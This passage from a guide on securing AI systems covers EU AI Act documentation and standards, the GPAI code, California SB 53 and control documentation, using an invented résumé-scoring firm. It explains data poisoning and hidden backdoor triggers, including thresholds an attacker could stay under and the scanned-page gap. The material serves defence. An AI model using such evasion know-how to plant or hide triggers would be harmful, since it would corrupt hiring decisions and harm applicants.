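Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before putting the system into service and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. The cybersecurity entry covers only the "cybersecurity measures put in place". A provider could perhaps meet this requirement with a list of control names, from which an outsider would learn very little. Other entries require more, including the origin of the training data, dated and signed test reports, and a detailed description of the risk management process.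 Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes how the 2026 amendments also simplify documentation for somewhat larger companies.

Those amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply generally from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have safety rules. Systems already in use get a grace period until their design changes significantly. The hiring firm shouldn't count on this, because it may be hard to argue that a model retrained after every hiring round still has the same design.

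### The unfinished cybersecurity standard

Article 15 doesn't specify what counts as "appropriate", and a harmonised standard is supposed to help clarify it. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that anyone who follows the standard complies with the part of the Act it covers. ETSI's EN 304 223 doesn't have this status for the AI Act, so the hiring firm could meet all 49 of the standard's requirements and would still have to show separately how it complies with Article 15.

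Two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the harmonised standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that one standard has been published while the rest are still under development. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies the published standard as EN 18286, which covers quality management under Article 17.

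The draft on cybersecurity, CEN and CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282, May 2026), sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five kinds of problem in Article 15. For data poisoning, the hiring firm could prevent some attacks by holding new applications in a separate store, detect others by looking for unusual phrases, respond by blocking the release, and resolve the problem by removing bad records and retraining. The draft uses "control" more narrowly than most security documents do, to mean a measure that limits or contains the consequences, such as a recruiter's review of the ranking.

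The draft also has clauses on testing and documentation, and it is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is adequate. It doesn't cover ordinary IT security, so the firm would need to take its controls for passwords, backups and network protection from another source. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider can use an alternative if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation.

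The public in Germany could comment on the draft standard prEN 18282 until 15 July 2026 (DIN, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, 2026). To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI drafts could skip the final vote after a positive public enquiry and that any comments would be left for the next edition. If they do this for prEN 18282, the first edition may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

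### Rules for the most capable models

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do so.

A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter first sets a security goal, which names the attackers its protections should withstand. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, and the company must consider its models' current and expected capabilities. It then chooses mitigations to meet the goal. An appendix lists objectives and measures for achieving them, such as a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encryption with at least 256-bit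 security, background checks and independent security reviews. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

The company describes its goal and mitigations in a model report for the EU's AI Office, along with how the mitigations meet the goal and how far they match outside guidance, such as RAND's security levels. If the company departed from the appendix, it has to explain why its alternative is good enough. An official can therefore question the goal as well as the mitigations. The public may see only a summary of the report, or none of it.

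Signing the code does not give a legal presumption of conformity. The European Parliament points out that only harmonised standards do, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer uses cybersecurity practices to protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by employees or outsiders.

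The law doesn't set a minimum strength for that protection. A developer with modest security could meet this duty by publishing an accurate description of it. But the developer must also follow its own framework, and the state can seek penalties if the developer doesn't or if it makes materially false statements about complying. The developer may redact details that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets, provided it describes and justifies the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Readers can use the published frameworks to compare what developers promise, but probably not how well the protection works.

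### Weighing a fixed minimum against selection by risk

A fixed minimum makes organisations easier to compare. A customer choosing between two résumé-screening companies could check both against the same 49 requirements, whereas the companies' risk scores might use different scales and limits. A minimum also helps a company that lacks the expertise for a good threat analysis. And it is hard to argue away when a release is late, because the standard still requires the test even if a manager persuades colleagues that the likelihood of poisoning is only 2.

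Protecting the hiring firm's applicants is an even better reason for a minimum. They bear most of the harm from a poisoned model, and many would never find out why they didn't get an interview. A firm that follows its own risk tolerance has little financial reason to protect them. ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act both require the firm to consider harm to people, but the firm still rates that harm itself. For employment systems, the provider also carries out the Act's conformity assessment itself.

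On the other hand, a general rule can fit a particular system badly. ETSI requires that training data not based on public data be present only in the training and development environments. That works for a developer that collects a dataset and trains on it. The hiring firm trains on résumés that its recruiters also need in the live applicant database, so it can't follow the rule literally. Assessing its actual system would lead to a more useful measure, such as protecting both copies equally well and limiting who can move records between them.

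An organisation may also stop adding controls once it has met the minimum. None of these standards and laws calls for the hiring firm to test pairs of résumés that differ by one phrase. The firm came up with that test by tracing an attack through its own system.

Even the minimum requirements leave a lot to judgement. ETSI lets operators consider their risk tolerance, the AI Act requires "appropriate" cybersecurity, and the EU code allows alternative measures. Two companies can both say they check their training data but run very different checks. The rules are firmest in requiring an organisation to do something and keep a record of it.

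It is sensible for a minimum to require an inventory, a test before release and a record of where the training data came from, because almost any organisation that trains a model needs them. How strict the test should be depends much more on the system, so a risk assessment is a better way to decide that than a general rule. If the criteria in prEN 18282 prove specific enough for two assessors to reach the same conclusion, a standard could also set more of the requirements for how strict the test should be.

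The hiring firm can use both approaches in its statement of applicability by recording whether each control comes from a risk, an outside requirement or both. If a later assessment lowers the poisoning score to 6, the firm may reconsider a control it chose only because of that score, but it will know to keep any that meet an outside requirement.

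## Putting controls in place and dividing responsibility

The hiring firm has chosen SI-10, the check on incoming data, and can explain why it needs the check. Nobody has built it yet, and the company that supplied the model may be responsible for part of the work. The firm has to build its own part, find out what the supplier does, and make sure that together they cover the whole control.

### One control from selection to operation

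The firm first makes the data science lead the owner of SI-10. The software lead runs the pipeline where most of the checking will happen, but the data science lead knows more about what a poisoned record might look like. As owner, the data science lead will have to decide whether to hold back records when a release is already late. The software lead writes the code. Joint ownership would be riskier because each lead could assume the other was reading the suspicious résumés.

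Next, the firm fills in the blank in SI-10 for the inputs to check with "résumé files, the parser's output and hiring results". It also has to set a threshold that SI-10 doesn't require, for how common a phrase must become before the pipeline holds back the résumés containing it. The firm chooses phrases that appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 earlier résumés and now appear in more than one in 100 (invented figures, like all the firm's numbers and dates).

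The firm then allocates the control by deciding which component does which part. Kressel and colleagues consider it normal for one control to appear under several elements of a system. Here the portal, the separate store for new applications and the applicant database will each do part of the checking.

The firm tests these controls before relying on them. In its earlier test, the check held back 30 of 40 fake résumés. The firm also needs to know how often the check holds back genuine ones. Suppose it runs the check on 2,000 résumés from old hiring rounds and the check holds back 60. At five minutes each, a reviewer needs five hours to read them. If nobody has five hours, people will start approving résumés without reading them, and the control will fail even though the code works.

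A change elsewhere in the system can also invalidate a successful test. DoD tells data scientists to retest a model after administrators fix a security problem in the infrastructure or application, in case the fix affected how the model works. The hiring firm should likewise repeat its test after updating the parser, because the check can only find phrases that the parser passes on.

The firm can now record a status for each part of the control.

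| Part of SI-10 | Component | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reject damaged or oversized files | Portal | In place |
| Hold back résumés with suddenly common phrases | Store for new applications | Partial: works on text files but not on scanned pages |
| Refuse a result for someone who had no interview | Applicant database | Planned for the next hiring round |

SI-10 as a whole is partial. A figure such as "60 per cent implemented" would be less useful, because an attacker who learned about the gap could upload scanned pages. The firm should also call a part "in place" only if it runs on real applications and has passed its test. Buying or installing a product isn't enough.

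### Drawing the system boundary

A security plan covers the components inside the system boundary, and DoD bases its authorizations on that boundary. The infrastructure that hosts a model needs an authorization to operate, but the model doesn't get a separate one. Staff assess the model separately and add the results to the host's authorization package, along with records of where the model came from, how it has changed and how it performed in tests. Adding a model to an approved system usually doesn't require a new authorization, but the authorizing official can require one, and DoD expects one if the risk has changed.

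The hiring firm's boundary includes the portal, parser, scoring service, applicant database and training pipeline. The firm's plan would be quite different if one of the main components were outside that boundary.

If a contractor ran the training pipeline, the firm would receive each new version of the model as a finished product. The firm's plan would cover the tests it runs on delivery but not the controls on the training data. DoD addresses this by requiring an authorized environment for development too, with controls on what moves between environments. A private firm may have no such rule, so there could be no plan that covers its training pipeline.

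The firm rents its servers, so an outside cloud company already runs part of the host. The firm can't inspect that company's buildings and has to rely on someone else's assessment. Whether that assessment is enough depends on the data. DoD accepts a FedRAMP authorization on its own for public information, but a cloud service that handles non-public information has to meet additional DoD controls. The hiring firm could reasonably accept a basic certificate for a server that holds job adverts and ask for more before storing résumés there.

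If the supplier hosted the model too, the firm would send it résumés over a network and get scores back. The firm could no longer scan the model file or decide who can copy it, and would mainly control the connection. DoD assesses such connections under CA-3, the control on information exchange, including the data streams the AI system depends on. It also requires an agreement that sets out how the two systems interact and with what authority. One purpose of the agreement is to keep security staff from mistaking the AI system's activity, such as copying an entire applicant database at two in the morning, for an attack.

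### Common, inherited and hybrid controls

A common control is one that an organisation sets up once and shares among several systems. The hiring firm's login service, for example, protects payroll as well as the scoring service. The résumé system inherits that control, so its plan can refer to the login service instead of describing it again. A system can also inherit controls from another company, such as the guards and locks at the cloud company's data centre. If a system inherits only part of a control and must provide the rest itself, the control is hybrid.

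Kressel and colleagues advise organisations to review their common controls and adjust them for AI where necessary. The firm's central logging service might record who logged in and which files they opened. That is probably enough for payroll, but it doesn't show which hiring rounds' data went into a model or which version of the model produced a score. The pipeline and the scoring service have to log that themselves. Event logging (AU-2) is therefore a hybrid control for the résumé system, even if it is a common control everywhere else in the firm.

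A model can also inherit protection from the infrastructure around it. DoD wants model developers to see the vulnerabilities that assessors found in the infrastructure, so that they know how much protection the model gets. If the firm's storage encryption has a flaw, the model file is exposed too, and the data science lead can't account for the flaw without knowing about it.

Controls on AI services are typically hybrid, according to Kressel and colleagues, whether the service runs on premises or in the cloud. The organisation has to work out exactly which parts it can inherit and which it must perform, and should do so while allocating and documenting the controls. An entry such as "AC-6: inherited from supplier" is usually incomplete. The supplier can limit what its own staff can reach, but only the hiring firm knows that a recruiter has left and should lose her account.

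### One control for four kinds of organisation

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on cloud and AI security, has tried to work out much of this division in advance. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) introduces the Alliance's catalogue of 247 control objectives in 18 domains, up from 243 in the 2025 edition. The catalogue builds on an older one for cloud services and has a domain of 13 controls for protecting models. For each control, a spreadsheet lists the owner, the life cycle stages it applies to and the threats it addresses.

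The Cloud Security Alliance also explains how organisations in different roles should implement the controls. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* is for companies that develop and deliver models. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* is for companies that deploy models and manage the connections between AI services. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) is for organisations that build the products people use, and *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) is for organisations that use AI products and services. The fifth role is the cloud service provider.

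The text of each control is the same for every organisation, but what it covers depends on the organisation's role. AIS-09, on input validation, requires an organisation to check inputs for signs of attack, failure or unwanted behaviour, and to filter, change or block them where necessary. AIS-08 covers the security of APIs, through which one program sends requests to another.

| Role | AIS-09 input validation | AIS-08 API security |
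|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training data, model inputs and API requests | Permission to use the model, and tests against injection and model theft |
| Orchestrated service provider | API inputs, settings of running services and data passing between services | Authorisation flaws, and managing and replacing the keys that services use |
| Application provider | What users type or upload, login data and the application's own APIs | User logins, and keys for connecting to the model or other services |
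| AI customer | Whether the provider's validation is adequate and connects securely to the customer's systems | Whether the provider's keys and permissions meet the customer's standards |

The hiring firm should read all three versions of AIS-09, for AI customers, application providers and model providers. It is the model supplier's customer, but it is also an application provider because it built the portal, and it does part of a model provider's job whenever it retrains the model. The customer version is mostly about checking the provider. If the firm followed only that version, it could ask the supplier a few questions and mark AIS-09 as complete without checking any résumés.

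The guidelines divide the work better than they explain how to do it. Much of the guidance on AIS-09 concerns policies, approvals, templates and staff training, and similar passages appear under many other controls. The Alliance suggests that model providers test how well their models withstand crafted inputs, but this doesn't show the hiring firm how to recognise a poisoned résumé.

The Alliance's comparisons with other standards also need some care. Bregkou reports that ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the 247 objectives, partly covers 97 and misses only five. This seems generous, since that standard's Annex A contains little technical security. She describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a source of high-level requirements and the matrix as a way to carry them out, so "no gap" may only mean that the standard has a general requirement on the same subject. A firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001 shouldn't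 assume it has those 145 controls in place.

### Dividing three controls with the model supplier

The hiring firm's supplier delivered the model as a file and doesn't host it. The two companies write down who does what for access control, logging and input validation.

| Control | Supplier | Hiring firm |
|---|---|---|
| Access control (AC-3, AC-6) | Limits who can change the original model and its training data | Limits who can read or replace the firm's versions, résumés and scores |
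| Logging (AU-2) | Records changes to the original model and who approved its release | Records logins, retraining, releases and the model version behind each score |
| Input validation (SI-10) | Checks the data for the original training | Checks files at the portal and records before retraining |

The supplier is responsible for controlling access to the model before delivery and the firm is responsible afterwards, because neither can restrict what the other's staff do with the file. Responsibility for logging is divided at the same point, but the two sets of records have to match up. If someone later finds a problem in the original model, the firm needs to know exactly which release it received, and the supplier needs to be able to trace that release to a training run.

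The two companies have divided input validation between them, but neither has agreed to check résumés for hidden triggers before the model scores them. Kressel and colleagues describe how an attacker can use poisoned data to plant a trigger that does nothing until a particular input arrives, then makes the model produce the output the attacker wants. Suppose the supplier missed such a trigger, and an applicant who knows about it puts it in a résumé. The portal accepts the résumé because the file is valid, and the recruiter sees a high score from the model. The firm searches for suspicious phrases only when the résumé is about to become training data, and one applicant can't make a phrase common enough to stand out. The firm's test before release covers only the phrases that someone thought to try.

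Both companies have an entry for input validation, so the table doesn't show this gap. The firm finds it by following one résumé from the portal to the score and asking at each step who would notice a problem.

Only the firm sees the résumés, so it should check them. For example, it could score each résumé twice, once as written and once without its unusual phrases, and alert the recruiter if the scores differ a lot. The supplier is more likely to hear that its model contains a trigger, perhaps from another customer, and should have to pass on what it learns. ETSI's standard already requires developers to tell operators about AI security threats they can't resolve. The Cloud Security Alliance's STA-11 also calls for contracts to cover incident communication, logging, changes to the service, the right to audit and the division of security responsibilities.

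The Alliance recommends rehearsing the response to an incident that a supplier reports. The hiring firm could ask the supplier to send a test warning on a Friday afternoon and see how its staff respond. It might find that the warnings still go to a former employee.

### Substitutes, deviations and unfinished controls

Some controls won't fit the firm. AC-5 requires separation of duties, but only one engineer has the skills to maintain the pipeline, and that engineer could both change its code and switch off the approval step for new models. The firm therefore needs a compensating control. For example, the pipeline could send a copy of every log entry to storage the engineer can't alter, and the IT manager could read the entries after each release.

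The plan should explain why the original control is impractical and how well the substitute deals with the same risk. Here the substitute is weaker, because AC-5 would prevent the engineer from releasing a tampered model, whereas the IT manager would discover the tampering after release, perhaps after the model had scored applicants for several days.

DoD requires system owners to document such deviations in the security plan so that the authorizing official can take them into account. If a deviation leaves a risk that nothing else reduces, the owner must also track it in a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), which lists weaknesses, the steps for fixing them, the people responsible and the deadlines.

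The missing check before scoring belongs in such a plan. Until the check is ready, the firm has recruiters read the full résumé of anyone they intend to interview.

| Milestone | Owner | Due | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier agrees to report any trigger it learns about | Head of recruitment | 30 November 2026 | Signed contract amendment |
| Scoring service compares scores with and without unusual phrases | Software lead | 15 January 2027 | Approved code change |
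| Check flags at least 36 of 40 résumés with planted triggers | Data science lead | 31 January 2027 | Test report |

The last milestone matters most, because the firm could meet the other two and still have a check that doesn't work. The Cloud Security Alliance likewise recommends that application providers test again after a fix and keep the results from before and after. Customers should also follow up on serious findings in a supplier's audit report and verify that the fix works for their own use of the product.

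A system can sometimes start running before its listed weaknesses are fixed. DoD allows an authorization with conditions when steps were skipped or evidence is inadequate, if the POA&M lists the deficiencies. If the team can't fix a high or critical scan finding before deployment, the authorizing official must either refuse authorization or justify the approval in the POA&M and note the remaining risk.

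DoD also uses these plans for some risks that an official has accepted. For example, an official may accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system, but has to justify this in a POA&M and an exception to policy. A reader should therefore check the dates as well as the entries. If the hiring firm postpones its January deadline three times, it has in effect accepted the risk of hidden triggers, and the head of recruitment should either sign for that risk or make someone finish the work.

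### What suppliers disclose

The supplier is responsible for part of each control in the division above, so the firm needs some evidence that the supplier does its part. The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to ask for audit reports, certificates, security policies, and procedures for incidents and changes. It also suggests requiring suppliers to name the other companies they depend on, and asking for evidence of controls specific to AI, such as those for handling data.

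Suppliers can share the first group fairly easily because they prepare most of those documents for many customers. Some also publish their answers to the Alliance's questionnaire of 320 questions through its STAR programme. Information about the model itself is harder to get. Kressel and colleagues write that commercial large language models are trained on huge, ill-defined datasets and that vendors don't describe the contents well. For some models, nobody outside the company knows where the training data came from or how the developer optimised the model. The supplier may have good reasons to withhold this information, since the data could include personal details or trade secrets, and a full account of its checks for data poisoning would help an attacker evade them.

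A larger customer can probably negotiate stronger security terms with a supplier. DoD tells its organisations to put security standards into contracts and to hold suppliers to the same standards as themselves. A hiring firm that buys one model has much less bargaining power. Its contract may include a right to audit, but for independent assessments, the Alliance advises customers to read the provider's report and look for gaps that affect their own use. The firm should check whether the report covers the environment where the supplier trained the model, not just the supplier's office network.

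It also helps to ask specific questions, because the supplier will say yes to "Do you validate your training data?" The firm would learn more by asking what the supplier looked for, how many planted examples its checks found and how soon it would warn customers about a trigger. The supplier can answer these questions without handing over any training data. Until it answers them, the firm should record the supplier's part of SI-10 as unconfirmed and rely more heavily on its own tests.

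## Writing a control description

The hiring firm has built part of SI-10 and agreed with its supplier on who does the rest, but so far the details are in code, emails and the memories of two people. If the data science lead left, a colleague would struggle to work out whether the pipeline should have held back a particular résumé. The firm's statement of applicability gives the reasons for having the control but not how it works. The firm therefore needs a control description, a written account of how one control works in one system. In US practice, this is called an implementation statement.

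Control descriptions go in the plans covered by NIST's SP 800-18 Revision 2, *Developing Security, Privacy, and Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Plans for Systems* (Licata, McWhite and colleagues, 2026). Its public draft (Licata, McWhite and colleagues, 2025) calls for enough detail to implement each control and to assess whether it is effective, a standard many descriptions would not meet.

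### Two descriptions of SI-10

SI-10 is one sentence long. It requires an organisation to check the validity of whichever inputs it names in the blank. Someone in a hurry could describe the firm's control like this:

> The system checks the validity of résumé uploads and rejects invalid inputs in accordance with company policy. Status: implemented.

This only restates the requirement with the blank filled in. It would be equally true of a firm that only checks whether each file opens and one that searches for poisoned data. An assessor could upload a damaged file and see what happens, but could not tell from this description how the system should treat a valid file with an odd phrase in it.

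An assessor could design a test from the following version. The details are invented, and some come from earlier stages of the example.

| Part | Description |
|---|---|
| Requirement | SI-10 for résumé files and the parser's output. A separate entry covers hiring results. |
| Components | Applicant portal; separate store for new applications |
| Mechanism | The portal rejects files that are too large or do not open. When a hiring round closes, the store counts the phrases in the parser's output and holds back every résumé that contains a suddenly common one. The training pipeline cannot read a held résumé until a reviewer releases it. |
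| Parameter values | Largest file: 10 MB. A phrase is suddenly common if it appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 earlier résumés and appears in more than 1 in 100 this round. |
| Responsible roles | The data science lead owns the control and approves changes to the thresholds. The software lead maintains the code. A data scientist reviews held résumés within five working days. |
| Status | Portal: in place. Store: partial, because it does not check scanned pages. |
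| Inherited portion | The supplier checks the data for the original training. Unconfirmed. |
| Known limits | The store misses ordinary phrases and phrases that few applicants use. Neither component looks for hidden triggers before scoring; the plan of action sets a deadline of 31 January 2027 for that check. |
| Evidence | Test reports, settings file and review log in the security folder; the IT manager grants access. |

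The requirement is narrower here than in the short version. Hiring results have their own entry because the check on them doesn't exist yet, and a single status of "implemented" would have hidden that.

An assessor who knows the components can see that the control needs two tests, because the portal and the store check for different things at different times. The assessor can then use the mechanism to predict the result of each test. For controls built into hardware or software, Licata and colleagues likewise suggest recording the planned inputs, the data sources and the expected outputs.

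The parameter values let the assessor test the control more exactly. In a round of 2,000 résumés, a phrase has to appear in more than 20 to count as suddenly common. The assessor can invent a phrase, plant it in 20 text files and expect the store to let them through, then plant it in 21 and expect the store to hold all 21. If the store behaves differently, either the code or the description is wrong. By the same arithmetic, a group of 15 attackers would go unnoticed, which the firm might not have realised until it wrote the numbers down.

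The short version refers to "company policy" but doesn't name anyone. With the roles filled in, the assessor can ask the data scientist how many résumés are waiting and compare the answer with the five-day limit. The roles also matter when someone wants to raise a threshold because a release is late.

The draft's example statuses include "planned/implementation incomplete" and "implemented as planned". The exact labels matter less than giving each component its own status, as the firm already does.

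SI-10 is a hybrid control because the supplier does part of the work. For hybrid controls, Licata and colleagues want the plan to identify who is responsible for each part. For a fully inherited control, copying the provider's description into the plan would only create a second version to maintain.

The draft's list of details does not include known limits as a separate item, although a plan can refer to risk assessments and to plans of action and milestones. The firm should still include known limits in the description. Otherwise an assessor might test only text files, see the store catch every one, and report that the control works.

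The last row gives the location of the evidence. Licata and colleagues also want organisations to check that authorised reviewers can open the documents a plan refers to. A link to the data science lead's private folder would be no use to reviewers after she left.

A reasonable rule is to include a detail if changing it would change how someone tests the control or what result they should expect. Further detail may not help. If the firm pasted in the parser's source code, few people would read it, and it would soon be out of date.

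### The system security plan

The system security plan combines these descriptions with the information needed to understand them. In the draft, the plan starts with the system's name and an identifier that stays the same for the system's lifetime. It then covers the people responsible, the system's operational status and purpose, the kinds of information it handles and how much harm the loss of that information would cause. Diagrams show the system's boundary, its components and the direction of data flows. After the control descriptions, the plan covers exchanges with other systems, relevant laws and the location of supporting documents.

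The diagrams make the SI-10 entry much easier to verify. A reader can see that new applications pass through the separate store before reaching the training pipeline. If a diagram also shows a direct line from the applicant database to the pipeline, résumés may be reaching the training set without going through the check.

The guide covers two other plans, one for privacy and one for risks from suppliers, and an organisation can combine all three. The privacy plan deals with harm that can arise even when everyone's actions are authorised. Under SI-10, for example, when the store holds back a résumé, a data scientist who would not normally see it reads the applicant's name and work history. The firm could reduce that exposure by showing the data scientist only the suspicious phrase and the sentences around it.

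An organisation writes much of the plan before it builds the controls. An authorizing official approves the planned set, and in the draft only that official can accept the risk of removing a control from the baseline. Approval at this stage lets the team start work but doesn't allow the system to operate. If the team builds a control differently, it has to update the plan to describe the control as built. A plan nobody has updated since approval may therefore not match the system.

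NIST released the final revision on 30 June 2026, replacing an edition from February 2006. According to NIST's *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans*, the new edition adds the privacy and supply chain plans, drops old categories such as "major application" and emphasises data that software can read. NIST also published example outlines, useful for organisations that keep their plans as ordinary documents. US federal agencies must have system plans, but the guide is voluntary for a private company like the hiring firm.

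The guide is for computer systems in general. The draft's inventory of components includes serial numbers, software versions and licence expiry dates, but has no entry for a model or its training data.

### What AI adds to the record

NIST's outline for predictive AI partly fills that gap with its guidance on baseline configuration (CM-2), which includes AI libraries, models and pipeline settings. The hiring firm's test results are meaningful only alongside the versions that produced them. The firm might record that it tested SI-10 with "parser 3.2 and training set 14, used for model 14". The training set needs its own version number because two models trained with identical code on different résumés would score applicants differently. The firm can keep the full list of versions in an AI bill of materials (an inventory of a system's models, data and software) and refer to it in the description.

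If the parser is a language model, the description should also include the version of its system prompt, where the firm keeps it and who can change it. If someone changes the prompt from copying each résumé exactly to summarizing the applicant's experience, the summaries will leave out the odd phrase and the store will never count it. SI-10 will then stop working even though nobody has changed its code or thresholds.

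A filter's threshold should come with measured error rates. In the firm's test, the store held back 30 of 40 fake résumés, or 75 per cent. If the 30 it caught were all text files and the ten it missed were all scanned pages, that figure reflects only the mix of files in the test, so it is better to record the two results separately. The firm should also record that its check held back 60 of 2,000 genuine résumés, or 3 per cent, because someone could catch more fakes by loosening the definition of a suspicious phrase, which would give the reviewer far more to read.

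Even a result of 30 out of 30 is closer to one passed test than to 30, because all the fakes contained the same phrase, and once the store flags a phrase it holds every text file that contains it. If the firm tried 30 unrelated phrases and caught them all, it could use the standard approximation that after n independent tests with no misses, the true miss rate is probably below 3/n (with 95 per cent confidence). For 30 phrases, that limit is 10 per cent. The estimate covers only phrases like those in the test, so it would not apply to attackers who stick to common words.

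AI systems that can act need a list of what they may and may not do. The firm could write, "The parser can read one résumé and write one record. It cannot open other files, query the applicant database or use the network." An assessor can turn each restriction into a test, for example by uploading a résumé with hidden instructions to open another applicant's file. For an agent with more freedom, the list should also include the actions that need a person's approval.

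A supplier that hosted the parser could replace the model without changing the model's name or telling the firm. The description should record whether the contract allows this, whether the firm can insist on a fixed version and how the firm would notice a change. For example, the firm could run the same 50 résumés through the parser every night and compare the results. A language model may give slightly different answers each time, so the firm would first have to measure the normal variation. If the firm has no way to notice a change, that is one of the control's known limits.

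### Descriptions that software can read

A person would have trouble searching a hundred security plans for every system that uses a particular component. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a set of standard formats for this kind of work. NIST began developing it in 2016 with FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services.

OSCAL has separate files for the stages of the work. The catalogue contains the text of each control, with a labelled blank for each parameter. A profile selects controls from the catalogue and can fill in the blanks, so a baseline or an overlay can be written as a profile. The system security plan refers to the profile and describes how each component implements each control. Assessment results record what the assessor found and refer to the system security plan through an assessment plan. Suppliers can also publish component definitions, which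 describe how their products implement controls, and customers can use these in their own system security plans.

Shared identifiers link the files. The following fragment of the hiring firm's plan is shortened. A complete file would have more identifiers and an entry for the portal.

```json
{
  "control-id": "si-10",
  "set-parameters": [{
    "param-id": "si-10_odp",
    "values": ["résumé files", "parser output", "hiring results"]
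  }],
  "statements": [{
    "statement-id": "si-10_smt",
    "by-components": [{
      "component-uuid": "5b1f0c9e-6c1d-4e0f-9a57-2f8d3f1c7a10",
      "description": "Holds back résumés with a suddenly common phrase.",
      "implementation-status": { "state": "partial" }
    }]
  }]
}
```

The label `si-10` matches the control in the catalogue, and `si-10_odp` identifies the blank in that control. The long number identifies the store for new applications, which the plan describes elsewhere. With these links, a program can list the controls in the profile that have no description, or every control that depends on the store. If an assessor finds that SI-10 doesn't work, the program can also mark the entry for revision.

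FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* lists FedRAMP's parameter values beside their OSCAL labels, such as `ac-06.08_odp` for the blank in AC-6(8). Software can insert the values into a plan, so nobody has to retype them.

The format doesn't improve the description itself. A program can check that the description field contains text and that the status is an allowed value, but both the short version of SI-10 and a false statement would pass that check.

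Few companies have used OSCAL for FedRAMP. FedRAMP (2026) reports that it processed more than 100 authorizations under its established Rev5 process in 2025, and none of the submissions used OSCAL. The formal participants in the first pilot of its newer process, 20x, had to provide machine-readable material, and they didn't use OSCAL either. FedRAMP says industry quickly adopts things that reduce cost, complexity and risk but has shown little interest in OSCAL. Another reason may be that the company that wrote a plan has to do the work of converting it, while most of the benefit goes to government staff who have to compare many plans.

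FedRAMP has since made machine-readable data compulsory, but with its own templates in JSON, a common text format for data and one of those OSCAL can use. The new rules, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, came out in June. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), they become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will stop accepting applications for new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027. A law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), explains that only the machine-readable version of the rules is authoritative and the human-readable version is for reference.

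To get a Class B certification, for systems where a failure would do limited harm, a cloud company must submit an overview of its package, a Security Decision Record and an example or real copy of its regular report to customers (FedRAMP, 2026). The record replaces the control descriptions. For each relevant requirement or control, it covers how the company implemented and validated it and what the assessment found. According to Schellman, an assessment firm, the overview replaces the base system security plan under Rev5. Information that used to be in one long document is now in several smaller ones.

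Much of the content will still be prose. When FedRAMP set out its plans for the new rules, it expected most of the material to be semi-structured text, with Word and Excel files no longer acceptable. This is sensible, because an explanation of why the store misses scanned pages doesn't fit into a data field the way a threshold does. OSCAL is also still in use. In a May 2026 preview of the rules, FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) requires federal agencies to have compliance tools that can read and produce both OSCAL and JSON.

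The hiring firm doesn't sell cloud services to the US government, so it doesn't have to follow any of this. With only one system to document, it could use a spreadsheet with a column for each part of the description and convert it later if a customer asks.

### What outsiders can read

NIST's control PL-2 requires an organisation to protect its system plans from unauthorised disclosure and modification, as the copy on Open Security Architecture shows. Licata and colleagues suggest limiting what each person can see according to their role, with extra restrictions on information about weaknesses and on technical details such as network addresses. Outsiders therefore rarely see a full plan.

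AI developers do publish other documents, such as system cards, which accompany the release of a model and describe what it can do, how the developer tested it and which safeguards it has. Some developers also publish a summary of their security or a framework that covers how they protect model weights. California now requires the largest developers to publish such a framework. These documents vary a lot, so the following comparison is general.

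| | Internal security plan | System card | Published security summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | One system and everything inside its boundary | One model or a family of models | The company's general approach |
| Mechanisms | Described for each component | Mostly safeguards on the model's behaviour | Types of measure, such as encryption or access limits |
| Measurements | Results of control tests | Results of capability and safety tests | Few or none |
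| Weaknesses | Listed with owners and deadlines | Mostly weaknesses of the model | Seldom specific |

A system card describes the model, so even a long one full of measurements may not reveal whether one employee could copy the weights. A security plan covers the computers, people and procedures around the model. A security summary is closer to that subject, but a statement like "we restrict access to model weights" has the same fault as the short description of SI-10, because it would be true whether five people at the company had access or 500.

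FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) require cloud companies to publish current information about their service, both in human-readable form and as JSON. Companies can share the rest of their certification data through any platform that meets FedRAMP's rules on access, accuracy and transparency. This lets customers see more than the general public can.

Companies have good reason to keep parts of their control descriptions secret. If the hiring firm published its SI-10 description, attackers would know to put their phrase in no more than 20 of 2,000 résumés, or to upload scanned pages until the firm closes that gap. A frontier developer's list of unfixed weaknesses would be far more useful to a thief, and some could take months to fix.

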